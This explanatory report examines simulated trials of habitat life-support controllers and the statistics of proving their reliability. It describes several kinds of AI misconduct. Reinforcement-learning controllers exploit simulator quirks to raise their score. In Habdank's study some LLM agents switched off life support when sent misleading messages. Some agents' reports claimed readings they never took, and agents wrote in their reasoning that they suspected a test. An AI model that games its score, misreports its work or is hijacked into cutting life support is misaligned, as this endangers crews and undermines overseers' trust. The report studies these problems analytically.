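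Kortenkamp and Bell were working on some of these limits. They planned to add adjustable time steps. A team at Vanderbilt was building a detailed model of the water system, including its pumps and valves, and checking it against data from a NASA hardware test.

### CASE's four hours

The longest reported run of CASE lasted about four hours. Choi reported it in *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive* on 21 November 2018, the day *Science Robotics* published Bonasso's own article. IFLScience's *Scientists Have Created AI Inspired By HAL 9000* gives that article's title as "CASE: A HAL 9000 for 2021".

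The simulated base came from an earlier study of how people supervise automation. In the demonstration Bonasso and his colleagues described, a laptop ran the planner, the ontology and the dialogue manager, while a Linux workstation ran the procedures and the simulations. Choi reports no gas leak or other fault during the four hours, so the run may not have tested CASE's ability to reschedule.

Four hours is too short to test control of the air, so a crew's survival for that long is almost no evidence that CASE controlled the life support well. If the base had BioSim's default cabin, the carbon dioxide would have stayed within NASA's limit with the remover switched off throughout. Even in the 100-cubic-metre cabin, air that started clean would only just have reached the limit by the end.

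The run is better evidence on coordination, because a planner, a set of procedures, simulated robots and human users worked through a schedule together for half a working day without the software getting stuck. That is hard to achieve when so many programs exchange messages. The researchers told Choi that CASE needed more work before it could run an actual base. Their next step was to take it to practice bases where volunteers live as if on another world.

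### NASA's eclipse test

NASA gave a harder trial to its Vehicle Systems Manager, the software that ran a simulated dormant habitat through a 55-minute eclipse. *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, describes several days of testing at Johnson Space Center. Part of the habitat was real, including the power distribution units, three flight computers and three network switches. Software simulated the other seven electrical loads.

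Every five minutes a power controller forecast how much energy the habitat could use over the next two hours, and the Systems Manager sent back a schedule of which loads would be on. To introduce a fault, the team could send a hidden command that opened or closed a power switch without registering as a command, so that the change looked like a failure. They also corrupted messages between computers and disconnected flight computers. The trial had eight scenarios:

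| Scenario | What the software had to do |
|---|---|
| Normal running in sunlight | Follow the schedule and raise no false alarms |
| Normal running through an eclipse | The same, on battery power |
| One flight computer fails | Continue on the other two |
| Two flight computers lose power | Continue on the one that is left |
| Corrupted messages | Outvote them, using the copies from the other computers |
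| One battery lost during the eclipse | Switch off some loads and make a new schedule |
| The battery comes back | Recognise the repair and recharge |
| Fault in a unit that recovers hydrogen from methane | Switch off the Sabatier reactor that supplies the methane |

The lost battery was the most demanding. Each battery stored 3.78 kWh, and the rules let the software use 30 per cent of that, or 1.134 kWh. Five minutes into the eclipse the switch connecting one battery failed. The power controller shed the three loads with the lowest priority, which together drew 1.1 kW. The remaining loads drew about 1.31 kW, and over a 55-minute eclipse they would have used

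1.31 kW × 55/60 h ≈ 1.20 kWh,

which was still too much. The next load on the list was a rack of experiments with a freezer, which could be off for no more than 30 minutes before the samples warmed up. The scheduler switched it off for the full 30 minutes. That saved 0.1 kWh and brought the total to about 1.10 kWh, just within the limit.

The team reported that every program did its job in all eight scenarios. For the battery problem, the software found a schedule that switching off loads in order of priority would have missed, but its margin was only about 3 per cent. If the loads had drawn 4 per cent more power than listed, the schedule would have broken the rule, although the battery would still have been more than two-thirds full. The listed figures for the seven simulated loads were invented to make the scenarios interesting, and the team did not test what happened when equipment used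 more energy than forecast.

The software first switched off the oxygen generator's fan, a cabin air fan and the atmosphere monitor. The team classed these loads as non-essential, which is reasonable in a habitat with nobody aboard. With a crew asleep inside, switching them off would stop the air moving in part of the cabin and remove the instrument that might reveal the problem.

Of the 159 faults in the habitat's fault model, 152 were in the power system, two in the computers and only five in life support. For the Sabatier reactor and the hydrogen unit, the team played back recordings from earlier hardware tests. These recordings captured how real machines behaved, including their faults, but they did not change in response to the software. The team could therefore test whether the software detected a fault, but not whether its response helped or harmed the machine. Aaseng and colleagues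 add that the two machines have far more possible faults than the team had data for.

Frank compares the 159 faults in the habitat model with about 5,000 in the model that the same fault management software uses for Orion, NASA's crew capsule, and considers Orion the better stress test. His group later expanded the habitat from 13 loads to 24, with roughly 50 operating constraints. Larger models are harder to test because faults can occur in combination. A model with 159 faults has about 12,600 possible pairs, and one with 5,000 has about 12.5 million. At a minute per pair, a single simulator would need almost 24 years to test the larger set, so engineers have to choose which combinations to test.

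### A controller that found the simulator's quirks

People wrote the procedures and priorities that CASE and the Systems Manager follow. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher scores. It can need thousands of attempts, many of them disastrous, so researchers train it in a simulator.

Two groups did this with BioSim in 2004. Quasny and Pyeatt (2004) trained a controller for the water recovery system alone in *Reinforcement Learning in the Control of a Simulated Life Support System*. A Texas Tech thesis of the same title reports that missions under the learned controller lasted nearly 450 days, despite noisy sensors and imprecise actuators, and ended for a reason other than a water shortage. The Johnson team's real water processor also ran for 450 days. At its 2003 speed, BioSim could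 simulate that many days in about a minute.

The thesis concludes that the controller was effective because a water shortage no longer ended the mission. That is a fair conclusion about the water system, but that system shares power with all the others, and its evaporator uses a lot of power. A controller that kept the water tanks full by running the evaporator constantly could shorten the mission by leaving another system short of power, and it would still count as effective by this measure.

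Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, trained a controller for the whole habitat to make the mission last as long as possible. It found strategies that were not obvious and outperformed an expert-designed controller by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation.

A system is linear if its response is proportional to its input, so that doubling the input doubles the effect. Real life support is often nonlinear. *Nonlinear Dynamic Models in Advanced Life Support* (2002) lists several causes, including delays in feedback and limits on how much a tank can hold or how fast a machine can work. For example, once a tank is full, any more water the processor makes is wasted, so a controller does better if it slows the processor down before then and uses the power elsewhere. A controller that learned this in BioSim would have learned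 something true about real life support, and it might well beat an expert who had set the processor to a constant rate, which is why the result counts as a success.

The simulator also has quirks that no real habitat shares. BioSim's machines have no pumps or valves, so switching them on and off every hour need not wear anything out in the model. If frequent switching happened to save a little power in the simulation, the learning program would adopt it to raise its score, but on a real base the same habit could wear out a pump in months. When a controller beats the expert's score, it is therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether its strategy would work on a real base or only in the simulator.

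Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, and exploiting mistakes in the simulator is often an easy way to raise it. The more thorough the search, the more likely it is to find them. A controller designed by an expert can also rely on such a mistake, but usually by accident. Engineers can check for this by running the finished controller in a second simulator written by other people, or by changing the first one slightly, for example by making the machines 10 per cent less efficient. A strategy that depends on a mistake will often fail, while one based on real physics should get only somewhat worse.

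The choice of score can mislead in a similar way. Kortenkamp and Bell tested BioSim with a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best designs from each round, mixes them and changes them at random. It could vary features such as crew size and tank size, and it scored each design by mission length. After about 600 trials, mission length had levelled off near the theoretical limit. But a score based only on duration is likely to favour designs with few people and huge tanks, and it rates a long mission with a hungry, exhausted crew as highly as an equally long one with a healthy crew. Kortenkamp and Bell therefore suggested scoring controllers by how much useful work the crew gets done, which falls when people are short of oxygen, food or sleep.

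*A Methodology for Resilience-based Design* uses reinforcement learning to allocate life support resources in normal and abnormal conditions. It argues that nobody can plan for every disturbance, so the controller should learn to adapt. However, a controller trained in a simulator learns only from the disturbances the simulator includes. It may cope with new disturbances that resemble those, but testing it in the same simulator cannot show whether it will.

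### Language models in charge of a stable habitat

The most recent BioSim trial, reported in Habdank's *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), tested LLM agents built on Claude, GPT and Grok models. Most of the study concerns sabotage, but 38 full-length episodes had no interference, and these are the ones relevant to routine control.

The habitat had four people in five compartments, with 90 cubic metres of air in total. Each episode began with 24 simulated hours in which the equipment ran without the agent. A separate program then woke the agent every four hours, up to 24 times, so an episode lasted at most 120 simulated hours. At each of these watches the agent could read the air in every compartment, inspect equipment, list faults, and change flow and power settings. Between watches the equipment ran on the settings the agent had left.

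In the 38 undisturbed episodes, no agent switched off life support and only one crew member died. BioSim's health model gives each crew member a small random chance of dying in every simulated minute. The chance rises when air, water or food is poor but never falls to zero, so a death does not prove that the agent made a mistake. Of all 590 full-length episodes in which life support stayed on, 19 (about 3 per cent) had between one and three deaths, so one in 38 is in line with the overall rate. At that rate, a 500-day mission would almost certainly lose someone even if the software worked perfectly, so deaths are a poor measure of a controller's performance.

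The absence of disasters is limited evidence of safety. Habdank set up the habitat to be stable by default, so that life support would deteriorate only if the agent gave a command that caused it. The undisturbed episodes included no equipment faults, so an agent that woke up every four hours, read the panel and did nothing would have been just as successful. The episodes do show that these agents kept a working system running for four days of simulated time without giving an unprompted harmful command. This is useful evidence because nobody can rule out such a command by reading through a language model's program. But the agents were in control for only about 150 days in total, which is far too short to show that serious errors are rare.

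The air was also worse than one would expect from the survival figures. In the episodes without interference, the carbon dioxide reading peaked at 1.67 per cent of the air, or about 6.9 mmHg at the habitat's normal pressure of 55 kPa. That is more than twice NASA's hourly limit and not far below ARIA's 7.6 mmHg threshold for impaired thinking. A brief peak is less serious than an hourly average at the same level, and the habitat's design may have been responsible rather than the agents. Still, the results would have been less favourable if the trial had counted time outside NASA's limits instead of deaths.

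Four-hour watches would matter more if something broke. If carbon dioxide removal stopped just after a watch in a habitat this small, the carbon dioxide level would rise from that of clean air to above NASA's limit shortly before the next watch. The agent would therefore need an alarm to wake it.

Habdank scored the episodes from the simulator's records because agents' written reports sometimes disagreed with the record of what they had done, and some claimed readings they never took. A crew that relied on an agent's reports would not have that protection. An automated reviewer excluded 173 of the study's 893 episodes for technical reasons, such as runs that did not finish or tools that never connected. That is reasonable in a study of how agents respond to persuasion, but in a reliability trial an agent that stops responding halfway through has failed, and excluding those runs would make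 the controller look more reliable than it is.

### Agents that wrote about being in a simulation

Early versions of the habitat contained signs that it was simulated. Equipment readings were zero at the first watch because the machines had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Timestamps counted up from zero, and the crew had placeholder names. One agent identified BioSim from its sensor names. Another opened files outside its workspace and found material that revealed the test.

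Some of the problems were errors in the simulator. Crew members briefly vanished from their compartments, and some flows came out at the wrong scale when Habdank shortened BioSim's time step. These errors could have changed which crew members survived, so any result from before the repairs would have partly reflected the bugs.

Habdank fixed the errors, let the equipment run for a day before each episode, and gave the crew the names of real astronauts. After that, agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports. For some models, though, the study also recorded a reasoning trace, which is text the model produces while working out what to do. Habdank searched the traces from the first six watches, before any interference, for words such as "simulation" and "simulator":

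| Model | Episodes with a trace | Episodes whose trace used such a word |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 54 (75%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 25 (34%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 14 (20%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 11 (8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 1 (3%) |

The words did not appear in the agents' instructions or in any reading they received, so they came from the models. The count is rough, because one agent might use the word "simulated" while reasoning about how the equipment behaves, and another might take the habitat for a test without writing it down. The Claude and GPT-5.6 models returned no traces, so nobody can tell how often they did the same.

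LLM agents pose a new problem for life support trials because their guess about whether the crew is real can affect what they do. NASA's Systems Manager carries out its plans in PLEXIL, a language that gives the same result whenever it receives the same sequence of inputs, so it will behave the same way in a simulation as in a real habitat if the readings match. An LLM agent might take more care in a simulation because it expects to be graded, or less because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Habdank's results do not fit a simple version of either idea. When the study sent agents misleading messages, some models switched life support off and others refused, and whether a model had called the habitat a simulation did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

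Designers can remove only the clues they know about, and removing them can stop agents from reporting that they suspect a simulation without ending the suspicion. Habdank judged the repairs by the agents' reports, which no longer raised the issue, but the newest Grok model still mentioned a simulation in its traces in three episodes out of four.

### Scoring an organisation

On a large base, a fault can also do harm because the right person does not hear about it or has no authority to act. *Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) simulates this problem on a Mars base with 93 LLM agents. Of these, 71 play human roles, such as commander or water engineer, and 22 control equipment. They work through 13 scripted situations, including a dust storm, a disease outbreak and a slow leak in the habitat. Wang ran each setting 20 times and varied the organisation's rules, for example whether a geologist could message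 the AI team directly or had to go through the operations director.

Each run received a score out of one, weighted 40 per cent on running time, 25 per cent on failures, 20 per cent on messages, and 15 per cent on handovers from a main operator to a backup. A failure could be a piece of equipment with nobody available to control it, a broken safety rule, or an item missing from the plan the agents had to write. Direct messages between teams cut the time for a day's routine planning from 232 to 192 seconds when the leader also changed to suit the task. Automatic handover to a backup cut the average number of failures in that scenario from 0.50 to 0.12 per run.

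The second figure needs caution because an average of 20 whole numbers should be a multiple of 0.05, and 0.12 is not. Several of the other failure averages, some as low as 0.01, have the same problem, so they cannot be simple averages of 20 counts.

The bigger limitation is that the score doesn't include cabin pressure. In the leak scenario, pressure falls by 0.2 kPa a minute, so a habitat that started at 55 kPa would reach NASA's minimum of 34.5 kPa in less than two hours if the leak continued. The agents must produce a plan for isolating the leak, a procedure for finding it, steps for patching it, and limits on how long people may stay in the area. An automatic check then confirms that these parts are present, so a complete plan that closed the wrong hatch could score well. A missing section in the plan also counts the same as a reactor with nobody at the controls.

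Unlike BioSim, Wang covers who takes over when an operator is unavailable. The calculation assumes that the main operator and the backup are unavailable independently, so if each is away 10 per cent of the time, both are away only 1 per cent of the time. A common-cause failure breaks this assumption, for example if the outbreak in another of the 13 scenarios makes both ill. The base's staff list has a similar weakness, because one engineer is the main operator for the air and water controller, the cabin pressure controller and the habitat alarms. If that engineer is unavailable, all three pass to backups at once.

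### What extra runs can and cannot fix

Simulation is the only practical way to see how a controller handles most rare faults. Disconnecting a battery five minutes into an eclipse, for example, would be too dangerous with a crew aboard. In a simulator, engineers can disconnect it at every minute of the eclipse, with each load switched on or off, and look for cases in which the schedule fails. Even a crude simulator is useful for this, because engineers can examine each failure and decide whether it could happen on a real base.

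A success is harder to interpret than a failure. Repeating a run averages out random effects such as sensor noise or BioSim's random deaths, but it does not correct a mistake that is present in every run. If the simulator mixes the cabin air perfectly, no number of runs will show the stale air around a sleeping astronaut. Repetition also won't expose faults that the designers left out, or wrong assumptions that the controller and the simulator share. For example, if the controller's diagnostic model uses the same equations as the simulated cabin, its predictions will match the simulated readings far better than they would match those from a real cabin.

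Simulated trials are more reliable for comparing controllers than for measuring how well any one of them would perform in a real habitat. If the simulated cabin is too large, every controller gets too much time to respond, but the one that responds faster will probably still do better. The comparison becomes unreliable when one of the controllers has trained in the simulator, because it may have won by exploiting the simulator's errors. A fair comparison would train or tune the controllers in one simulator and test them in another, on faults chosen by people who did not build either controller. It should also include a controller that does nothing, to show how much of the result comes from the habitat's own stability.

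## What a short failure-free run can show

CASE managed its simulated base for about four hours, and Habdank's agents looked after a working habitat through 38 episodes in which nobody interfered. Neither trial ended in disaster, but unreliable software can also get through a short trial. A simple calculation shows how unreliable it could be and still have a fair chance of passing.

### An upper limit on the failure rate

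Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT).

If λ is high, a long failure-free run is unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given the run less than a 5 per cent chance of success. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or 2.996, so the highest rate that remains possible is about

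λ = 3/T.

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

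For CASE, T is 4 hours, so the limit is 0.75 failures per hour. At that rate, a controller would break down every 80 minutes on average and have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the run without a failure.

In Habdank's trial the agent controlled the equipment for 96 simulated hours of each full-length episode. The 38 undisturbed episodes add up to 3,648 hours without an agent switching off life support or losing the whole crew. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.0008 per hour, or one failure every 51 days. One crew member died. Counting that death as a failure would change the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and raise the limit to 0.0013, but it is doubtful that it should count, because BioSim includes random deaths. Habdank reports the 38 episodes as a single group. A model that ran only ten of them would have 960 hours, and its limit would be almost four times as high.

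Now take a mission to Mars and back that lasts 900 days, or 21,600 hours. Suppose an agency will accept at most a 1 per cent chance that the life support software loses the crew. The failure rate can then be no higher than 0.01/21,600, or about 0.00000046 per hour. The failure-free time needed to show this is

T = 3 × 21,600 / 0.01 ≈ 6.5 million hours,

which is about 740 years, or 300 missions in a row. The 1 per cent is only an example, but even a target of 10 per cent would take about 70 years.

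| Failure-free running | Upper limit on failures per hour | Average time between failures at that limit | Chance of lasting 900 days at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASE's run, 4 hours | 0.75 | 80 minutes | practically none |
| One undisturbed LLM episode, 96 hours | 0.031 | 32 hours | practically none |
| All 38 episodes, 3,648 hours | 0.0008 | 51 days | about 1 in 50 million |
| One 900-day rehearsal | 0.00014 | 300 days | 5 per cent |
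| 6.5 million hours | 0.00000046 | 246 years | 99 per cent |

The last column is a worst case, and the real software may be far better. But even a complete 900-day rehearsal without a failure would not rule out a controller that fails on 19 missions out of 20 and was lucky in the rehearsal.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so the software must stay the same. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a self-driving car needs to drive after its software changes. In their example, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to show that the first version is as safe as a human driver. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that the second version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. A habitat controller built on a language model would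 face this problem often, because developers release new models every few months.

Each hour of testing must also be independent of the others. All of Habdank's episodes used one habitat configuration, and the crew followed a fixed schedule, so the agents faced nearly the same four days 38 times. An agent that coped once would probably cope again. In the extreme case, where every repeat was certain to go the same way as the first, the 38 episodes would provide only as much evidence as one, and the limit would be 0.031 failures per hour instead of 0.0008. The correct limit lies somewhere between these two figures, but it can't be determined from the results.

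Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may be correlated, a record with no failures justifies less confidence in some scenarios than a record with a few. A likely reason is that a perfect record could come from good software or from tests that keep repeating one another, and a few scattered failures make the second explanation less likely. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, good test results will eventually lower that confidence further.

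The hours must also be representative of the real mission. Habdank's undisturbed episodes contained no equipment faults, so the limit of 0.0008 covers only mistakes an agent makes in a healthy habitat, not how it would respond to a fault such as a stopped pump.

Finally, the evidence from a run depends on how failures are defined and recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can miss a danger or intervene when there is none. They found that when a log records the monitor's failures but not which kind each was, an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A habitat log has the same weakness if it records that a carbon dioxide alarm was wrong but not whether it woke the crew needlessly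 or failed to sound when the danger was real, which could kill them.

### Two papers from 1993

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing could never establish the reliability that aircraft need. Software does not wear out, and it is either right or wrong for any given input. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so from outside the failures look random and have a rate. (An LLM agent adds randomness of its own, because it may answer the same readings differently on two occasions.)

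Butler and Finelli's example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for one failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

The Mars target above, one failure in about two million hours, is about 4,600 times less strict than theirs. It also falls just short of what they called ultrareliable, which is less than one failure in ten million hours. It is therefore easier to demonstrate than the reliability of an airliner's flight controls, but no habitat test so far has come close to demonstrating it.

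Engineers normally repair the faults that testing reveals, so testing might lower the failure rate as well as measure it. Butler and Finelli examined data from six programs that became more reliable as their bugs were removed. For one program, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, while each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

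*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to restart the count of failure-free hours after each repair.

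Littlewood and Strigini gave a simple rule for software that has run for T hours without a failure. If nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

T / (T + t).

The software therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. After CASE's four hours, the chance of getting through 900 days would be about 1 in 5,400. After the 38 LLM episodes, it would be about 1 in 7, if all the assumptions above held. A 99 per cent chance would require 99 failure-free missions, or about 244 years. This is less than the 740 years required under the 3/T limit because the rule averages over all possible failure rates, while the limit uses one of the worst rates that could still have produced the result.

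They also warned against assuming that a result from one environment holds in another. An engineer can load a bridge with twice its normal weight and conclude that it will hold the normal weight, because more load means more strain. Software failures usually come from a particular combination of events rather than from extreme conditions, so a controller that survives a violent simulated dust storm may still fail on a quiet night when two sensors disagree.

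Standards bodies faced the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance for airliner software, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because the available methods of estimating them were not trusted enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing but states that it is very difficult to show ultra-high reliability that way.

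Looking back in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) disagreed with some engineers' conclusion that nobody should put a probability on software failure, because uncertainty remains whether or not anyone calculates it. They also disagreed with others who had used the 1993 argument to defend approving software on the strength of good working practices, which do not guarantee a reliable product. They denied having set a fixed number beyond which testing was useless, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Life support is worth examining separately because it is a slow system that takes few resources to simulate.

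### Adding evidence from outside the test

Assessors always know something about a controller before they test it, and a Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge. It gives each possible failure rate a probability before the test, called the prior, and then revises it with the results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the prior can act like a number of failure-free hours that the assessor adds to the real ones. To conclude after the 38 LLM episodes that the controller had a 99 per cent chance of running for 900 days without failing, the assessor would have to add about 2.13 million hours, and the episodes would supply less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

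A strong prior shortens the failure-free run needed. According to Zhao and colleagues, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor begins 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who begins only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. With the same formula, the 740 years required for the Mars target become about 186 for the confident assessor and about 1,280 for the doubtful one.

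The formula also shows how little a short test adds to confidence in a controller. Suppose an assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure, after 3,648 failure-free hours, that the controller meets the Mars target. The assessor would need to have been 94.99 per cent sure before the test that the controller was a hundred times better than the target.

It would be hard to justify so much confidence from a developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would need 18 successes out of 18 to reach 95 per cent. Those projects would also have to resemble the new one, and few space programmes have 18 comparable habitats. Someone would also have to know that each project had met its target.

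Strong prior confidence is more reasonable for a small, simple component. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a safety subsystem with one easily checked job, such as stopping the car. The equivalent in a habitat might be a circuit that starts a spare scrubber when the carbon dioxide level gets too high.

### Faster runs and more copies

Long runs are more practical in simulation. At its 2003 speed of 200 simulated hours per second, BioSim could simulate 6.5 million hours in about nine hours if the controller kept up. A simple program could do that easily, but a language model would be slower.

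For an agent that acts at intervals, the important number is how many times it acts. An agent that wakes every four hours has 5,400 watches in 900 days. To show that its chance of making a fatal mistake in that time is at most 1 per cent, it would need 3 × 5,400 / 0.01, or 1.62 million, watches without one. If each watch took a minute of computing, 100 copies could run them all in about 11 days.

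In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated that the test time for the aircraft target falls from over a million years for a program that handles ten inputs a second to about 32 years for one that handles one input an hour, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They considered this of little use for aircraft controls, which cannot be slowed down. They also pointed out that slow systems usually do more computing for each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. Both warnings apply to an LLM agent that reasons for several minutes about a fault.

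The statistical objection is therefore much weaker for simulated life support, and the main doubt is about the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when cheap computers had already made very long simulated tests possible. Confidence in such tests depends on whether the test equipment and the pass/fail check are trustworthy.

Their 1993 paper describes a way to include that doubt in the calculation. The assessor estimates the probability that an assumption is wrong and cautiously supposes that the system will fail if it is. If there is a 5 per cent chance that BioSim leaves out something that would kill the crew under this controller, the estimated chance of losing the crew cannot fall below 5 per cent, however many centuries the simulator runs. To meet a 1 per cent target, the assessor would first have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the simulator has no such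 omission.

Running many real systems at once avoids that problem but costs far more. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) cites a calculation by RAND, a US research institute, that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. For the Mars target, 100 habitats would have to run for more than seven years each, and nobody is likely to build that many. Using even more habitats would shorten the test, but then no habitat would reach the age at which some faults appear.

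### Backups and deliberate faults

Dividing the job between a main controller and a backup can also reduce the testing. If the two failed independently, each could fail in 10 per cent of missions and the pair would still meet the 1 per cent target, so each would need about 70 years of failure-free testing instead of 740.

Butler and Finelli thought the independence of the program versions was the hardest part to prove. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. Butler and Finelli also give an example where each version fails once in 100,000 hours and several versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, conclude that the versions were independent, and be wrong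 about the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why separate teams make the same mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. For example, a leaking carbon dioxide tank that produces the same readings as a faulty sensor could easily mislead two diagnostic programs written independently.

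Causing faults on purpose saves more time. Most of a habitat's operating hours are quiet and a decent controller handles them easily, so a test can skip them and include only the breakdowns. Suppose engineers expect ten serious equipment faults in 900 days. To keep the chance of losing the crew to 1 per cent, the controller can mishandle no more than one fault in a thousand. The 3/T formula works for faults as well as hours, so engineers would need to see the controller handle 3,000 faults without a serious mistake. If each fault took a day to play out on real equipment, one test rig would need about eight years, and ten rigs would need less than one.

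This is the most practical of the replies, but it still rests on guesses. If the mission turns out to have 20 serious faults, the risk doubles. The 3,000 faults must also resemble the ones that will occur, in the right proportions, and people tend to choose faults they have already thought of. Skipping the quiet hours also leaves out mistakes that a controller makes when nothing is wrong. Engineers can look for those mistakes in other ways if the controller is a fixed program with printed procedures, but an LLM agent needs a separate test during quiet hours.

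### How quickly bad air builds up

All these calculations assume that a failure is apparent as soon as it happens. A life support failure may go unnoticed at first, because the cabin holds enough air to keep the crew comfortable for a while after the equipment stops.

Habdank's habitat had 90 cubic metres of air and four people. By NASA's figures for a day with exercise, they would exhale about 173 g of carbon dioxide and use about 137 g of oxygen an hour. One mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 g, so the crew adds about 3.94 moles an hour. The gas law gives the pressure that a gas exerts in a container:

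P = nRT / V.

Here n is the number of moles, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is now the temperature rather than the length of a test, and V is the volume. At 22 °C, or 295 kelvin, an hour of breathing with no carbon dioxide removal adds

3.94 × 8.314 × 295 / 90 ≈ 107 pascals.

The partial pressure therefore rises by 1 kPa in a little over nine hours. That is 7.5 mmHg, almost exactly the level at which ARIA's designers expect impaired thinking.

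In a four-hour run the rise would be 0.43 kPa, or 3.2 mmHg. NASA's 3 mmHg limit is an hourly average. If the air began free of carbon dioxide, the average for the final hour would be only 2.8 mmHg, so the carbon dioxide remover could fail in the first minute without the cabin exceeding the limit. If the air began at 2 mmHg, the cabin would exceed the limit early, but the crew would probably still be working normally at the end, when the level reached about 5.2 mmHg.

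Losing the oxygen supply takes even longer to become dangerous. The crew consumes 137 g (4.27 moles) of oxygen an hour, which lowers its partial pressure by 116 pascals, or 0.87 mmHg, each hour. A four-hour run without any oxygen supply would lower the partial pressure by about 3.5 mmHg, while NASA's target range is 10 mmHg wide. Starting from 150 mmHg, the cabin would take about two days to fall to 108 mmHg, equivalent to 14.2 per cent oxygen at sea level. If the carbon dioxide remover had stopped too, carbon dioxide would put the crew in serious trouble well before then.

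A pressure gauge would give little warning of any of this. Breathing removes 116 pascals of oxygen an hour and adds 107 of carbon dioxide, so the total pressure drops by only about 9 pascals an hour, less than one part in 5,000 of the habitat's normal pressure.

If harm appears nine hours after a failure, a test that looks only for harm will miss any failure in its last nine hours. In a cabin of this size, that would cover CASE's whole run, so even the weak limit of 0.75 failures per hour would not apply to carbon dioxide removal. For carbon dioxide, the last nine of the 96 hours in each of Habdank's episodes do not count, which makes little difference. For oxygen, about 48 hours do not count, which halves the evidence and doubles the limit to about 0.0016 failures per hour.

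Researchers can avoid much of this loss by scoring sensor readings and equipment state as well as crew health. If carbon dioxide removal failed completely in the 90-cubic-metre cabin, a sensor accurate to 0.1 mmHg would detect it within ten minutes. In BioSim's much larger default cabin, carbon dioxide would rise by only about 0.2 mmHg in four hours, and a small sensor error could hide the change.

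### Failures that take months

Some failures develop so slowly that even accurate readings look normal for weeks. The best-known case is Biosphere 2, a sealed building in Arizona with its own soil, plants and animals, where eight people began living in 1991. *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar* reports that oxygen fell from 20.9 per cent to 14.2 per cent in 16 months, and that the operators had to add more.

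The oxygen fell because microbes in the rich soil used it to break down organic matter, releasing carbon dioxide. Rising carbon dioxide would ordinarily have been a clue to where the oxygen was going, but the building's concrete absorbed part of it and turned it into calcium carbonate. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* adds that a slow leak also contributed. It recommends that designers of closed habitats account for all the oxygen, carbon dioxide and water together, so that when some is missing in one place, people look for it elsewhere.

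The decline averaged about 0.4 percentage points a month, which is about 0.002 points over a four-hour run and about 0.06 over a 96-hour run. A sensor accurate to 0.1 points would have needed about a week to detect it. Someone would then have had to decide whether a drop that small was the start of a trend or normal variation in a building full of plants.

The urine processor on the International Space Station had a different kind of slow failure. It recovers water by distilling urine, which leaves an increasingly concentrated brine. In 2009, within about a year of the processor's arrival, solid calcium sulphate formed in the brine and clogged the distillation unit. Astronauts lose calcium from their bones in weightlessness and excrete it, so their urine contained more calcium than the urine engineers had used on the ground. NASA had to recover less water from each batch until it changed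 the chemicals it added to the urine.

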